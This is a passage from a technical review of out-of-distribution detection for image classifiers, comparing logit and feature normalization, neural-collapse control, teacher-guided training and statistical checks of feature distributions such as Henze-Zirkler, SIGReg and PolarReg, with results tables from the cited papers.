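|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.5% |
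| Cross-entropy with a penalty on length | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.7% |

The penalty made detection worse, so short logits alone don't help. With LogitNorm, ID logits are three times as long as OOD logits. For ten classes, the top probability is at most 35% for a logit vector of length 1.48 and at most 16% for one of length 0.49, so the softmax score reflects the difference in length.

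On CIFAR-100, average FPR95 fell from 79.8% to 58.5%. Accuracy hardly changed on either dataset, but the classifier's confidence became far too low. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 67 percentage points. Dividing all logits by a single temperature, fitted on held-out ID data, reduced this gap to 0.4 points.

### Normalizing the features instead

Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023), in *T2FNorm*, apply the same idea one layer earlier. They divide the feature vector $z$ by $\tau\|z\|$, with $\tau = 0.1$, and pass the result to the last layer. They do this in training and when predicting a class, but for the detection score they divide only by $\tau$ and keep the original length. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and the maximum softmax probability as the score, they found:

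| Training | ID feature length | OOD feature length | Ratio | FPR95, nine OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.1 | 53.4% |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.8 | 22.1% |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.0 | 19.7% |

When Regmi and colleagues also normalized the features for scoring, FPR95 rose from 19.7% to 48.7%, close to the ordinary network's 53.4%. Most of the improvement with this score therefore comes from feature length rather than better directions.

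T2FNorm also works with more scores than LogitNorm. On a DenseNet, LogitNorm did worse than ordinary training with the energy score and with DICE, a score that ignores the less important weights of the last layer. In the worst CIFAR-10 case, LogitNorm raised FPR95 from 30.3% to 73.9%, while T2FNorm lowered it to 20.0%. Regmi and colleagues suggest that LogitNorm makes the last-layer weights too uniform, so irrelevant features influence the logits.

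Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, proposed nearly the same change at the same time. They use no temperature, and their detection score is the length of the feature vector before normalization. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for only 60 epochs had an AUROC of 97.4% on house numbers and 88.7% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is unremarkable, since Mclaughlin and colleagues got 89.7% with the KNN score and a standard ResNet-18.

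Haas and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why feature length becomes informative when the loss does not depend on it. If the loss depends only on the direction of $z$, its gradient is at right angles to $z$, and a step of length $s$ changes the length of $z$ from $\|z\|$ to $\sqrt{\|z\|^2 + s^2}$. For example, a step of length 1 turns a vector of length 3 into one of length about 3.16. This extra length does not affect the loss, so it can accumulate until weight decay stops it. The argument is only approximate because training updates the weights rather than the features.

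The explanation predicts that images whose features change most in training end up with the longest feature vectors. Haas and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10, but they measured absolute change, which tends to be larger for long vectors anyway. The reason OOD images get short vectors is less certain. They suggest one possibility, that patterns common to many training images receive more updates, and unfamiliar images presumably contain fewer of these patterns.

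### ELogitNorm

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that LogitNorm damages the features. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the features had almost no variance in several directions, and a few other directions dominated. OOD features also gathered near the origin, as they do with cross-entropy. The researchers argue that LogitNorm encourages this, because dividing by the length of the logits is roughly like dividing by the features' distance from the origin.

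Their abstract describes the remedy, ELogitNorm, as an additional loss term, but the method actually replaces the divisor $\tau\|f\|$. The new divisor is the average distance from the features to the boundaries between the predicted class $m$ and the other classes:

$$D(z) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq m} \frac{f_m - f_i}{\|w_m - w_i\|}$$

Here $w_i$ is the last layer's weight vector for class $i$. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the three weight vectors are all one unit apart. The boundaries are then 1 and 2 units away, $D$ is 1.5, and the loss uses logits of 1.33, 0.67 and 0. Bias aside, doubling the features doubles both the logits and $D$, so the loss still does not depend on their length. The loss needs no temperature because the weight vectors set the scale.

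The theoretical argument that this prevents collapse is doubtful. Ding, Liu and colleagues point out that, with 512 features and ten classes, $D$ is zero on a 503-dimensional set, whereas $\|z\|$ is zero only at the origin. But LogitNorm divides by the norm of the ten logits, $\|f\|$, which can be zero on a 502-dimensional set, so the two losses hardly differ in this respect. The measured variances are better evidence, since they were spread more evenly across directions with ELogitNorm.

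The next table gives AUROC in percent, with the maximum softmax probability as the detection score. The ImageNet network is a ResNet-50, and the others are ResNet-18s. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| ID data | OOD data | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
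| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
| ImageNet | Near | 76.0 | 74.6 | 76.9 |
| ImageNet | Far | 85.2 | 91.5 | 93.2 |

Both methods improve far-OOD detection on every dataset. Near-OOD detection clearly improves only on CIFAR-10. On the other datasets, ELogitNorm mostly reverses the decline that LogitNorm causes. On CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, ELogitNorm lowered AUROC from 78.5% to 76.0%. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points on both CIFAR datasets and stayed the same on ImageNet-200.

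### Neural collapse

Other methods control how far the features spread within a class, which shrinks late in training through neural collapse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, define it by four properties:

1. The features of each class converge to their class mean, so the within-class covariance approaches zero.
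2. The class means become equally far from the overall mean and form the corners of a regular simplex, with the largest possible equal angles between them.
3. The last layer's weight vectors line up with the class means.
4. The classifier picks the class with the nearest mean.

In *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Haas and colleagues report that normalizing features during training makes ResNets collapse earlier and detect OOD images better. But in the 2023 paper, they blame collapse for discarding information about individual images.

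These accounts are compatible if one considers a feature's direction and length separately. In an ordinary network, collapse makes both nearly constant within a class. Normalized training lets the directions collapse but leaves the lengths free to vary. The 2023 paper found that variation in length shrank during ordinary training and grew with normalization. The earlier result is weak evidence that collapse itself helps, because normalization also made length informative. Haas and colleagues do not suggest that collapse is the only mechanism.

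### Preventing collapse in one layer and encouraging it in another

Harun and colleagues wanted a network that could both detect unfamiliar classes and provide useful features for learning them. They argue that these goals conflict. Tight clusters help separate ID from OOD images, but an encoder that discards all variation within its classes has less information for recognizing new ones. They therefore use different layers for the two goals.

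The encoder supplies features for learning new classes, so its loss discourages collapse. For a batch of $N$ images with encoder features rescaled to length one, the added term is

$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log \min_{i \neq n} \|z_n - z_i\|$$

An image contributes 2.3 to the term if its nearest neighbour is 0.1 away and 6.9 if the neighbour is 0.001 away, and the contribution grows without limit as the two images' features converge. The term comes from an estimate of the features' entropy, which Lee and colleagues dropped when deriving their Gaussian loss. Harun and colleagues give the term a weight of 0.05. They also replace batch normalization in the encoder with a method that treats each image separately. Batch normalization makes an image's features depend on the rest of its batch.

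Two more layers, called the projector, sit between the encoder and the classifier. The projector is meant for OOD detection, so its design encourages collapse. Harun and colleagues set the weights of both layers to simplex matrices, freeze them, and rescale the output to length one. Each simplex has one corner per output of the layer rather than one per class, so the frozen weights do not directly fix the class means.

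They trained three networks on ImageNet-100 and tested both layers on eight other datasets. Collapse is measured by the spread within classes relative to the separation between them, so lower values mean stronger collapse. Transfer error is the error rate of a new classifier trained on that layer's features to recognize the other datasets' classes. FPR95 is computed from the energy score.

| Network and layer | Collapse measure | Transfer error | FPR95 |
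|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-18, projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Small vision transformer, encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| Small vision transformer, projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

In every network, the encoder is better for learning new classes and the projector is better for detection. The two also differ in depth and in what they compute, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of collapse. Comparisons between projectors are more informative. On VGG17, freezing the simplex weights instead of training them lowered FPR95 from 74.0% to 65.1%, and normalizing the output lowered it from 68.9% to 65.1%. Both changes also strengthened collapse.

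The vision transformer doesn't fit this pattern. Its projector outputs were slightly less collapsed than the features of an ordinary transformer (2.75 against 2.47), yet its FPR95 was lower (83.2% against 90.2%), so something other than collapse must have helped.

The gains over ordinary networks are also less impressive because those networks did about as poorly as random scoring, which would give an FPR95 of 95%. The ordinary VGG17 had 94.9% and the ordinary ResNet-18 had 97.4%. Harun and colleagues used only the energy score in these tests, so a better scoring method might have achieved much of the gain without retraining.

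The choice of score could also explain why *Don't Collapse Your Features* reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that tight clusters distort the covariance needed for detection. Its Mahalanobis score divides by the within-class variance, so small errors in estimating the variance matter more as the variance approaches zero. The energy score doesn't use this variance. No experiment seems to have tested this explanation, and the evidence against centre loss was already weak.

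### Keeping features that reveal a foreign domain

Yang and colleagues made up for the domain information that single-domain classifiers lose by running a frozen DINOv2 network alongside the classifier. *Beyond the Class Subspace* describes Teacher-Guided Training (TGT), which needs DINOv2 only during training:

1. Compute the DINOv2 features $u(x)$ of every training image, and subtract their overall mean.
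2. Remove the directions in which the class means differ. Call the remainder $u_{\text{dom}}(x)$.
3. Attach a small extra network $h$ to the classifier, to predict $u_{\text{dom}}(x)$ from the classifier's features $z$.
4. Minimize $L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,[1 - \cos(h(z), u_{\text{dom}}(x))]$, where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy and $\lambda = 1$.
5. Discard DINOv2 and the extra network after training.

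All the training images come from one domain, and subtracting the mean removes whatever they have in common. The paper describes $u_{\text{dom}}$ as a domain signal, but it contains only variation within the classes, for example in texture or lighting. TGT works only if features that capture this variation also respond to images from other domains.

The paper measures information loss by the effective rank of the features. The effective rank is $r$ if $r$ directions share the variance equally, and lower if a few of them dominate. The table compares ResNet-50s with 2,048 features, trained with and without TGT on eight datasets.

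| Dataset | Classes trained / held out | Effective rank, ordinary | With TGT | Accuracy, ordinary | With TGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon (tissue slides) | 6 / 3 | 5.2 | 12.1 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Tissue (kidney microscopy) | 5 / 3 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 78.9% | 79.0% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 7 / 3 | 8.1 | 15.9 | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Fashion (clothing) | 7 / 3 | 6.2 | 18.0 | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Food | 67 / 34 | 65.3 | 117.1 | 52.9% | 57.8% |
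| Rock | 5 / 2 | 307.9 | 389.3 | 66.5% | 74.2% |
| Yoga (poses) | 4 / 2 | 4.5 | 47.0 | 84.8% | 80.7% |
| Garbage | 6 / 3 | 79.0 | 64.9 | 90.0% | 92.4% |

On six datasets, the effective rank of the ordinary network's features is close to the number of classes, so the features contain little information beyond the class. Rock and Garbage images vary more within each class, and their features vary along many more directions. TGT raised the effective rank on every dataset except Garbage.

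Detection improved on average for both foreign domains and the held-out classes. FPR95 here is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged, as in *OpenOOD v1.5*.

| Score | Other domains, ordinary | With TGT | Held-out classes, ordinary | With TGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |
| ViM | 26.4% | 15.7% | 70.1% | 60.7% |
| KNN | 35.0% | 22.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Energy | 52.7% | 41.7% | 73.9% | 67.5% |

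The paper's text gives 20.1% instead of 22.7% for KNN with TGT on other domains, and the gain is substantial either way. But with supervised contrastive training, the Mahalanobis score had FPR95s of 32.0% and 80.8% on the two tasks, both worse than with ordinary training.

Frozen DINOv2 features with the Mahalanobis score reached 1.1% on other domains, so TGT transfers only part of DINOv2's ability to recognize them. TGT helps much less when the classifier starts from DINOv2. In that case, the result on other domains with the Mahalanobis score improved only from 22.3% to 21.5%.

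The best weight $\lambda$ depends on the score. On EuroSAT, the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 on other domains stayed below 5% for all four weights tested, from 0.5 to 2. The energy score's FPR95 was 10.3% at $\lambda = 1$ but 23.1% at $\lambda = 1.5$.

### Choosing between a partial constraint and a full target

Normalizing features or logits during training is a sensible first choice for detecting far-OOD images. It takes a few lines of code and adds at most one temperature to tune. For single-domain data, TGT suits users who cannot run a second network at test time. If they can run one, it is probably better to keep DINOv2 as a filter, since it detects images from other domains far better than the classifier trained with its help.

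A full target distribution requires more work, because the user has to choose its form, balance the likelihood term against classification and check the fit. This is worthwhile if the application needs an actual density, for instance to generate artificial outliers as VOS does. If only the ranking of inputs matters, the case is weaker. Ding, Liu and colleagues compared ELogitNorm with CIDER, using the KNN score for both. AUROC, in percent, was:

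| ID data | Near-OOD, CIDER | ELogitNorm | Far-OOD, CIDER | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 92.6 | 94.7 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 80.6 | 82.7 | 90.7 | 96.1 |

ELogitNorm won every comparison. However, CIDER has no likelihood term, so the table doesn't show how ELogitNorm compares with methods that train features to fit a density. DRL, which has a likelihood term, reported an AUROC of 80.9% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, while ELogitNorm with KNN reached 77.1%. DRL used a larger network and five times as many epochs, and its CIFAR-100 tables conflict with each other. Still, users who mainly care about near-OOD images have some reason to test a full target distribution.

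The constraint also has to suit the detection score. A vMF density, the KNN score and Mahalanobis++ all ignore feature length, which provides most of T2FNorm's advantage. ELogitNorm's advantage depends on length less consistently. With the KNN score, ELogitNorm still raised far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 93.0% to 96.6%. On CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC only from 82.4% to 82.8% with the KNN score, compared with a gain of almost seven points with the maximum softmax probability.

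## Checking that the features follow the chosen distribution

Training features towards a distribution doesn't guarantee that they follow it. CIDER's clusters, for example, were almost 90 times as concentrated as its temperature implies. Anyone using the target density as a score should therefore check the fit on held-out ID images. Some statistics that measure fit can also serve as training losses, although the best-known one, SIGReg, misses large deviations when batches are small.

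### A checking procedure

1. Hold out some ID images before training. Afterwards, compute their features at the layer that the target distribution describes. For CIDER, this is the output of the projection head.
2. Compare the distances of these features from their class means with the distances that the target predicts.
3. Draw quantile plots along several directions.
4. Estimate the concentration or covariance of each class.
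5. Run a multivariate test on a few directions at once.
6. Draw artificial samples of the same size from the target and repeat steps 2 to 5 on them. This shows how much deviation chance alone produces.

For a Gaussian target with $d$ features, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the correct class mean follows a chi-squared distribution with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. With 512 features, about 95% of the squared distances should lie between 451 and 577. If nearly all are smaller, the clusters are tighter than the target. If many are too small and many too large, the features have heavy tails. For a vMF target, all feature vectors have length one, so one checks the distribution of the cosine between each vector and its class prototype instead.

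The quantile plots can miss a mismatch if the directions are poorly chosen. *LeJEPA* illustrates this with points that form an X. Drawing a first feature $x$ from a standard normal distribution and setting the second to $x$ or $-x$ with equal probability produces such data. Each feature is then exactly normal and the two are uncorrelated, but every point lies on one of two diagonal lines. A plot along either diagonal reveals the problem, because half of the projected points are exactly zero. *Igeood* tested the features of a DenseNet one at a time, which would not detect the X pattern, and found most layers close to Gaussian, with exceptions in the last block.

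Random directions alone aren't ideal, because each one averages over many features, and such averages tend to look Gaussian even when the features themselves are not. It makes sense to also include the directions in which a class varies most and least, and the lines between class means.

Estimates for single classes are unreliable when a class has few images. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class. If 100 feature vectors pointed in random directions in 128 dimensions, their average would have a length of about 0.1, which the usual approximation converts to a concentration of 13 instead of 0. Measuring the cosine between each held-out feature and the class prototype from training avoids this bias.

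### Why training features fit better than held-out ones

The loss acts directly on the training images, and a large network can pull the features of even unusual ones close to their class mean, with neural collapse as the extreme case. Training doesn't pull in unusual held-out images in the same way, so held-out features usually have a wider spread and heavier tails. A detector receives only new images, so its threshold should reflect their spread.

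The other reason is statistical and applies even if the network doesn't overfit. The means and covariances come from the training features, so they fit those features too well. If one estimates a class's covariance from $n$ images, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is about $d$ for those images but, for new images from the same Gaussian, about

$$\frac{d\,n}{n-d-2}$$

With 512 features and 5,000 images per class, as in CIFAR-10, this is 571 instead of 512. With 1,024 features and 1,200 images per class, as in ImageNet, it is about 7,060 instead of 1,024. *Out-of-distribution Detection* analyses the same instability in Mahalanobis detectors. Sharing one covariance across all ImageNet classes nearly removes the effect. Without a shared covariance, the artificial samples in step 6 should go through the same estimation, so that estimation error isn't mistaken for a poor fit.

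### The Henze-Zirkler test

A quantile plot covers one direction, while the Henze-Zirkler test covers all of them together. It first shifts and rescales the feature vectors of a class so that their mean is zero and their covariance is the identity matrix. It then compares their characteristic function with that of a standard Gaussian. For rescaled vectors $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the characteristic function is

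$$\Psi(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j e^{i\,t^\top y_j}$$

and for a standard Gaussian it is $e^{-\|t\|^2/2}$. Two distributions are identical if and only if their characteristic functions agree at every $t$. The test statistic adds up the squared difference over all $t$, with less weight on large values. *Testing for normality in any dimension based on a partial differential equation* (2019) gives it as

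$$HZ = (2\pi\gamma^2)^{-d/2} \int \left|\Psi(t) - e^{-\|t\|^2/2}\right|^2 e^{-\|t\|^2/(2\gamma^2)}\, dt, \qquad \gamma^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tfrac{n}{4}(2d+1)\right]^{2/(d+4)}$$

and large values count against normality. *Tests for multivariate normality* (2020) cites several simulation studies that favour this test, including one that compared 13 alternatives.

*Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (2024) uses a log-normal approximation to convert the statistic into a p-value. *Methods for Assessing Distributional Assumptions in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analysis* (2026) warns that the classical calibration may be unreliable and proposes a bootstrap. Simulation is simple for feature vectors because, if the data are Gaussian, the distribution of the statistic depends only on $n$ and $d$. One can therefore compare the measured value with values from simulated standard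 Gaussian samples.

Sun and colleagues applied the test to the features of a trained classifier and rejected normality for every class at the 5% level. They report this in a footnote, which gives neither the value of the statistic nor the number of features tested. The number matters because the test breaks down in high dimensions. An equivalent formula for the statistic contains the average, over all pairs of vectors, of

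$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}\|y_j-y_k\|^2\right)$$

With 1,000 images and 512 features, the rescaling makes the average squared distance between two vectors about 1,024, whatever their distribution. A typical pair of different vectors contributes about $10^{-117}$, while each vector paired with itself contributes 1. The statistic is therefore almost exactly $1/n$ for both Gaussian and most non-Gaussian features, and rounding errors can determine the p-value. The rejection by Sun and colleagues is weak evidence unless they first reduced the number of features. Müller and Hein's quantile plots and feature lengths are better evidence that ordinary features often aren't Gaussian.

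Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, describe a related problem for nearest-neighbour scores. If 50,000 points fill a 2,048-dimensional cube evenly, a smaller cube that holds ten of them needs sides 99.6% as long as those of the full cube. Real features are less evenly spread, which reduces the problem, but the Henze-Zirkler test loses this advantage because it gives every direction the same variance.

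The remedy is to project the features onto five or ten directions before testing. Every linear projection of a Gaussian is Gaussian, so rejecting normality for the projected features also rejects it for the full features.

Large samples cause the opposite problem, because the test then rejects normality even when the deviation is small. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applied the Shapiro-Wilk test, which covers one variable at a time, to 5,000 correct-class logits for each handwritten digit. The test rejected normality for every digit, with p-values below 0.00005. Yet its $W$ statistic, roughly the squared correlation between the sample's quantiles and those of a normal distribution, was between 0.983 and 0.998. These logits are close to Gaussian, and the deviation may be too small to affect detection.

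### Turning a test into a loss

Gradient descent can minimize a test statistic that changes smoothly with the features. The likelihood term keeps rewarding tighter clusters, whereas a loss that compares characteristic functions penalizes features that are either too tight or too spread out. For example, the characteristic function of a standard normal distribution is 0.61 at $t = 1$, but it rises to 0.88 if the variance is 0.25 and falls to 0.14 if the variance is 4.

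SIGReg, the loss introduced in *LeJEPA*, tests one direction at a time because multivariate tests require computation that grows at least with the square of the batch size. It draws $M$ random unit vectors $a$, projects a batch of $N$ feature vectors $z_n$ onto each, and averages a one-dimensional test, the Epps-Pulley statistic:

$$\text{SIGReg} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_a N\int \left|\varphi_a(t) - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 w(t)\,dt, \qquad \varphi_a(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n e^{i\,t\,a^\top z_n}$$

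Here $w(t)$ is a bell-shaped weight. The published code uses 256 directions by default, draws new ones at every training step, and approximates the integral with 17 points between −5 and 5.

The method relies on a version of the Cramér-Wold theorem, which states that two random vectors have the same distribution if and only if their projections onto every unit vector have the same distribution. This holds because the characteristic function of a vector at $t$ equals that of its projection onto the direction of $t$, evaluated at $\|t\|$, so the projections determine the characteristic function and hence the distribution. Training checks this condition only approximately, because it uses a few hundred directions and one batch rather than every direction and the exact distributions.

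*LeJEPA* also considers simpler tests. Matching a finite number of moments, such as the mean, variance and skewness, leaves many other distributions possible, and high moments make the gradients unstable. Tests that sort the projections are hard to run across several processors. The Epps-Pulley statistic avoids these problems, and its gradient is bounded.

SIGReg was designed for self-supervised encoders, which train without labels. Their main loss pulls together the features of different views of an image, and SIGReg keeps the features of all images from converging to one point. Its target is a single Gaussian for the whole dataset, but a classifier needs one cluster per class. One could subtract each class's mean from its features, divide by the class's target spread, and apply SIGReg to the result.

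Vaish, Ranem and colleagues (2026), in *SegReg*, adapt the loss differently. They train networks for medical image segmentation, which assign a class to every voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, of a scan. Their loss is

$$L = L_{\text{seg}} + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg} + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{i\in I_c}\|z_i-\mu_c\|^2$$

where $L_{\text{seg}}$ is the usual segmentation loss, $I_c$ contains the voxels of class $c$, and $\mu_c$ is their mean. Of the two terms added to the segmentation loss, only the last uses the classes. SIGReg still compares all the voxels together with a single Gaussian, which conflicts with forming tight, separate clusters. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the pull towards the class means has far more weight.

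SegReg improved segmentation on scans from other sites and scanners. The Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct segmentation on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by an average of 8.4 points for the prostate, 4.3 for the hippocampus and 1.7 for the heart. Vaish and colleagues measured accuracy on shifted data but did not test OOD detection.

### Batch size and unused dimensions

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that SIGReg accepts batches that fill only part of the feature space. They created batches of 256 vectors confined to a random 48-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space, and adjusted the vectors to minimize SIGReg. They set the acceptance threshold at the 95th percentile of SIGReg values for 1,000 batches drawn from a 64-dimensional Gaussian. SIGReg accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions and 90% of batches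 confined to 32.

To see why, suppose that the features have equal variance in $r$ of the $d$ dimensions and none in the others, with the correct total variance. A random direction combines used and unused dimensions, so the variance along it stays near 1. Across random directions, this variance itself varies, with a variance of

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}$$

This is the signal that SIGReg can detect. With $d = 64$ and $r = 48$, it is $32/3{,}168$, or about 0.010. The noise comes from estimating the variance along one direction from a batch of $N$ vectors. For true Gaussian data, that estimate has a variance of about $2/N$.

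| Dimensions in use, of 64 | Batch size | Signal | Noise | Ratio | SIGReg's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 256 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 1.3 | Accepts all batches |
| 32 | 256 | 0.030 | 0.008 | 3.9 | Accepts 90% |
| 48 | 1,024 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 5.2 | Rejects |

The signal must apparently be about five times the noise, at least for batches that have been optimized to pass the test. More directions don't help, because neither quantity depends on their number. More features make the problem worse. With 512 features and three quarters of the dimensions in use, a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.2 would require a batch of about 8,000. Testing each class separately wouldn't work on CIFAR-100, where a batch of 512 has about five images per class and the noise is 0.4.

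Das and Chaudhari also measured the participation ratio of trained features:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\text{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

It can be read like the effective rank and is at most $d$. For an encoder trained with SIGReg on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, it was only 40 out of a possible 64 after 200 epochs.

Small samples lower the participation ratio too. Das and Chaudhari note that 256 vectors from a perfect 64-dimensional Gaussian have a ratio of about 51. For 100 vectors in 512 dimensions, it would be about 83. A low ratio for a single class is therefore weak evidence of unused dimensions unless it is well below the ratio for artificial samples of the same size.

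### PolarReg

Das and Chaudhari's alternative, PolarReg, considers lengths and directions separately. A vector follows a standard Gaussian if and only if its length follows the chi distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, its direction is uniform on the sphere, and the two are independent. PolarReg enforces the distributions of length and direction but not their independence. Its basic version has two penalties:

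- For lengths, it sorts the lengths in a batch and penalizes the squared difference between each one and the matching quantile of the chi distribution.
- For directions, it computes the cosine between every pair of images and compares the sorted cosines with the quantiles for uniform directions, whose density is proportional to $(1-s^2)^{(d-3)/2}$ at cosine $s$.

The final version moves each feature vector towards a target calculated from the same quantiles, so the weights no longer need to be tuned for each dataset.

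Pairwise cosines reveal unused dimensions much more clearly than random projections do. For 256 vectors from a 64-dimensional Gaussian, the average squared cosine is 0.0156, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001. If the vectors fill only 48 dimensions, the average is at least 0.0170, which is 11 standard deviations higher. A batch of 256 is therefore large enough to detect the problem, and SIGReg fails partly because of the statistic it uses.

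Das and Chaudhari omit the independence penalty because they expect ambiguous images to have shorter feature vectors. The loss that pulls different views of an image together is lower when images whose views disagree have short vectors. On ImageNet-100, a linear classifier trained on the features was 78.9% accurate with SIGReg, 80.0% with basic PolarReg plus the independence penalty, and 81.0% with basic PolarReg alone.

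Unfamiliar images should then have short vectors too. Das and Chaudhari tested this on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet without labels, using feature length as the only detection score:

| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Galaxies | 0.80 |
| Aerial scenes | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.82 |
| Abdominal CT scans | 0.91 |
| Retina images | 0.95 |
| ImageNet, averaged over 8×8 pixel blocks | 0.99 |
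| ImageNet, strong blur | 0.76 |
| ImageNet, slight blur or half contrast | 0.50 |

These results are promising for a score that needs no labels or stored features, but Das and Chaudhari did not compare it with other detectors. The foreign datasets are far-OOD, and the altered ImageNet photographs would count as ID under the definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*. The test did not include unseen classes of ordinary photographs.

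Das and Chaudhari add that the threshold needs no calibration data, because it is a quantile of the chi distribution. With 256 features, rejecting 5% of ID images would mean rejecting images whose feature vectors are shorter than about 14.8. This works only if the feature lengths of held-out ID images follow the chi distribution, which AUROC doesn't test. The target density would also be the wrong score here, because a standard Gaussian has its highest density at the origin, and the shortest vectors would be scored as the most likely to be ID.

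### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom on held-out ID data | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to class means much larger than in training | Overfitting, or a covariance estimated from too few images | Compare with artificial samples; share or simplify the covariance |
| Distances much smaller than the target predicts | The likelihood term or classification loss rewards tight clusters | Re-estimate the spread on held-out images; set a minimum spread; add a loss that penalizes excess tightness |
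| Heavy tails in the quantile plots | Varying feature lengths, or a likelihood term with too little weight | Rescale the features to length one; raise the weight; use the KNN score |
| Average cosine far above the value implied by $1/\tau$ | The classification loss doesn't tie the temperature to the spread | Estimate the concentration from held-out cosines, then repeat the check |
| Very different spreads between classes | A shared covariance or concentration | Fit one spread per class if there are enough images |
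| Two or more peaks within a class | Distinct subgroups | Use several prototypes per class |
| Participation ratio well below that of artificial samples | Unused dimensions | Use larger batches, a penalty on pairwise cosines, or fewer features |
| The test rejects but the plots are nearly straight | A very large sample | Judge the size of the deviation and its effect on detection |
| The test accepts but the plots are clearly curved | Too few images or too many dimensions | Test a few directions with more images |
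| Good fit but poor detection | The encoder gives OOD images the same features as ID images | Change what the encoder learns, for example with negative training images |

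## Comparing shaped training with scoring a standard network

Features can fit their target distribution well and still be no better for detecting OOD inputs than the features of a standard network. Shaped training should therefore be compared with the best post-hoc score on a standard network. It beats that score on some convolutional networks, mostly for far-OOD images, but not on the one vision transformer tested below. Large pretrained networks now recognise unfamiliar classes of everyday photographs better than the shaped networks in the earlier sections, without labels or retraining.

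### Separating the loss from the score

Papers usually compare complete detectors, for example a new loss with the KNN score against cross-entropy with the energy score. The difference between two such detectors could come from either the loss or the score. To separate them, one computes every score on every network and keeps the following the same:

- the architecture and starting weights
- the number of epochs, the batch size and the augmentation
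- the data for tuning settings such as $k$ or the temperature
- the test sets, and the class that counts as positive in FPR95

Each network also needs several training runs, because FPR95 can vary by several points between them.

Published results for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 cover part of this grid. The table gives the average FPR95 over five OOD sets. All values are from Ming and colleagues except the KNN result for cross-entropy, which is from Zhang, Lu and colleagues. Both papers report 70.7% for the energy score with cross-entropy, so they probably used the same network.

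| Training loss | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 80.2% | 64.6% |
| Supervised contrastive | 67.2% | 60.2% |
| CIDER | 44.4% | 46.9% |

The cross-entropy network has an FPR95 of 83.1% when scored with the maximum softmax probability, a common baseline, and CIDER with KNN is 36 points lower. About half of that improvement needs no retraining, because scoring the cross-entropy network with KNN instead lowers FPR95 by 18.5 points. Supervised contrastive training lowers it by another 4.4 points, and CIDER's loss by a further 13.3.

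The apparent benefit of retraining also depends on the score. Going from cross-entropy to CIDER lowers FPR95 by 35.8 points with the Mahalanobis score but by 17.7 with KNN. The Mahalanobis score works poorly on cross-entropy features, so a paper that used it alone would make the improvement from the new loss look about twice as large as it does with KNN.

Averages hide large differences between OOD sets. The next table compares supervised contrastive training with CIDER, using KNN for both.

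| OOD data | FPR95, contrastive | CIDER | AUROC, contrastive | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 39.2% | 23.1% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| Places365 | 80.7% | 79.6% | 77.6% | 73.4% |
| LSUN | 49.0% | 16.2% | 89.3% | 96.3% |
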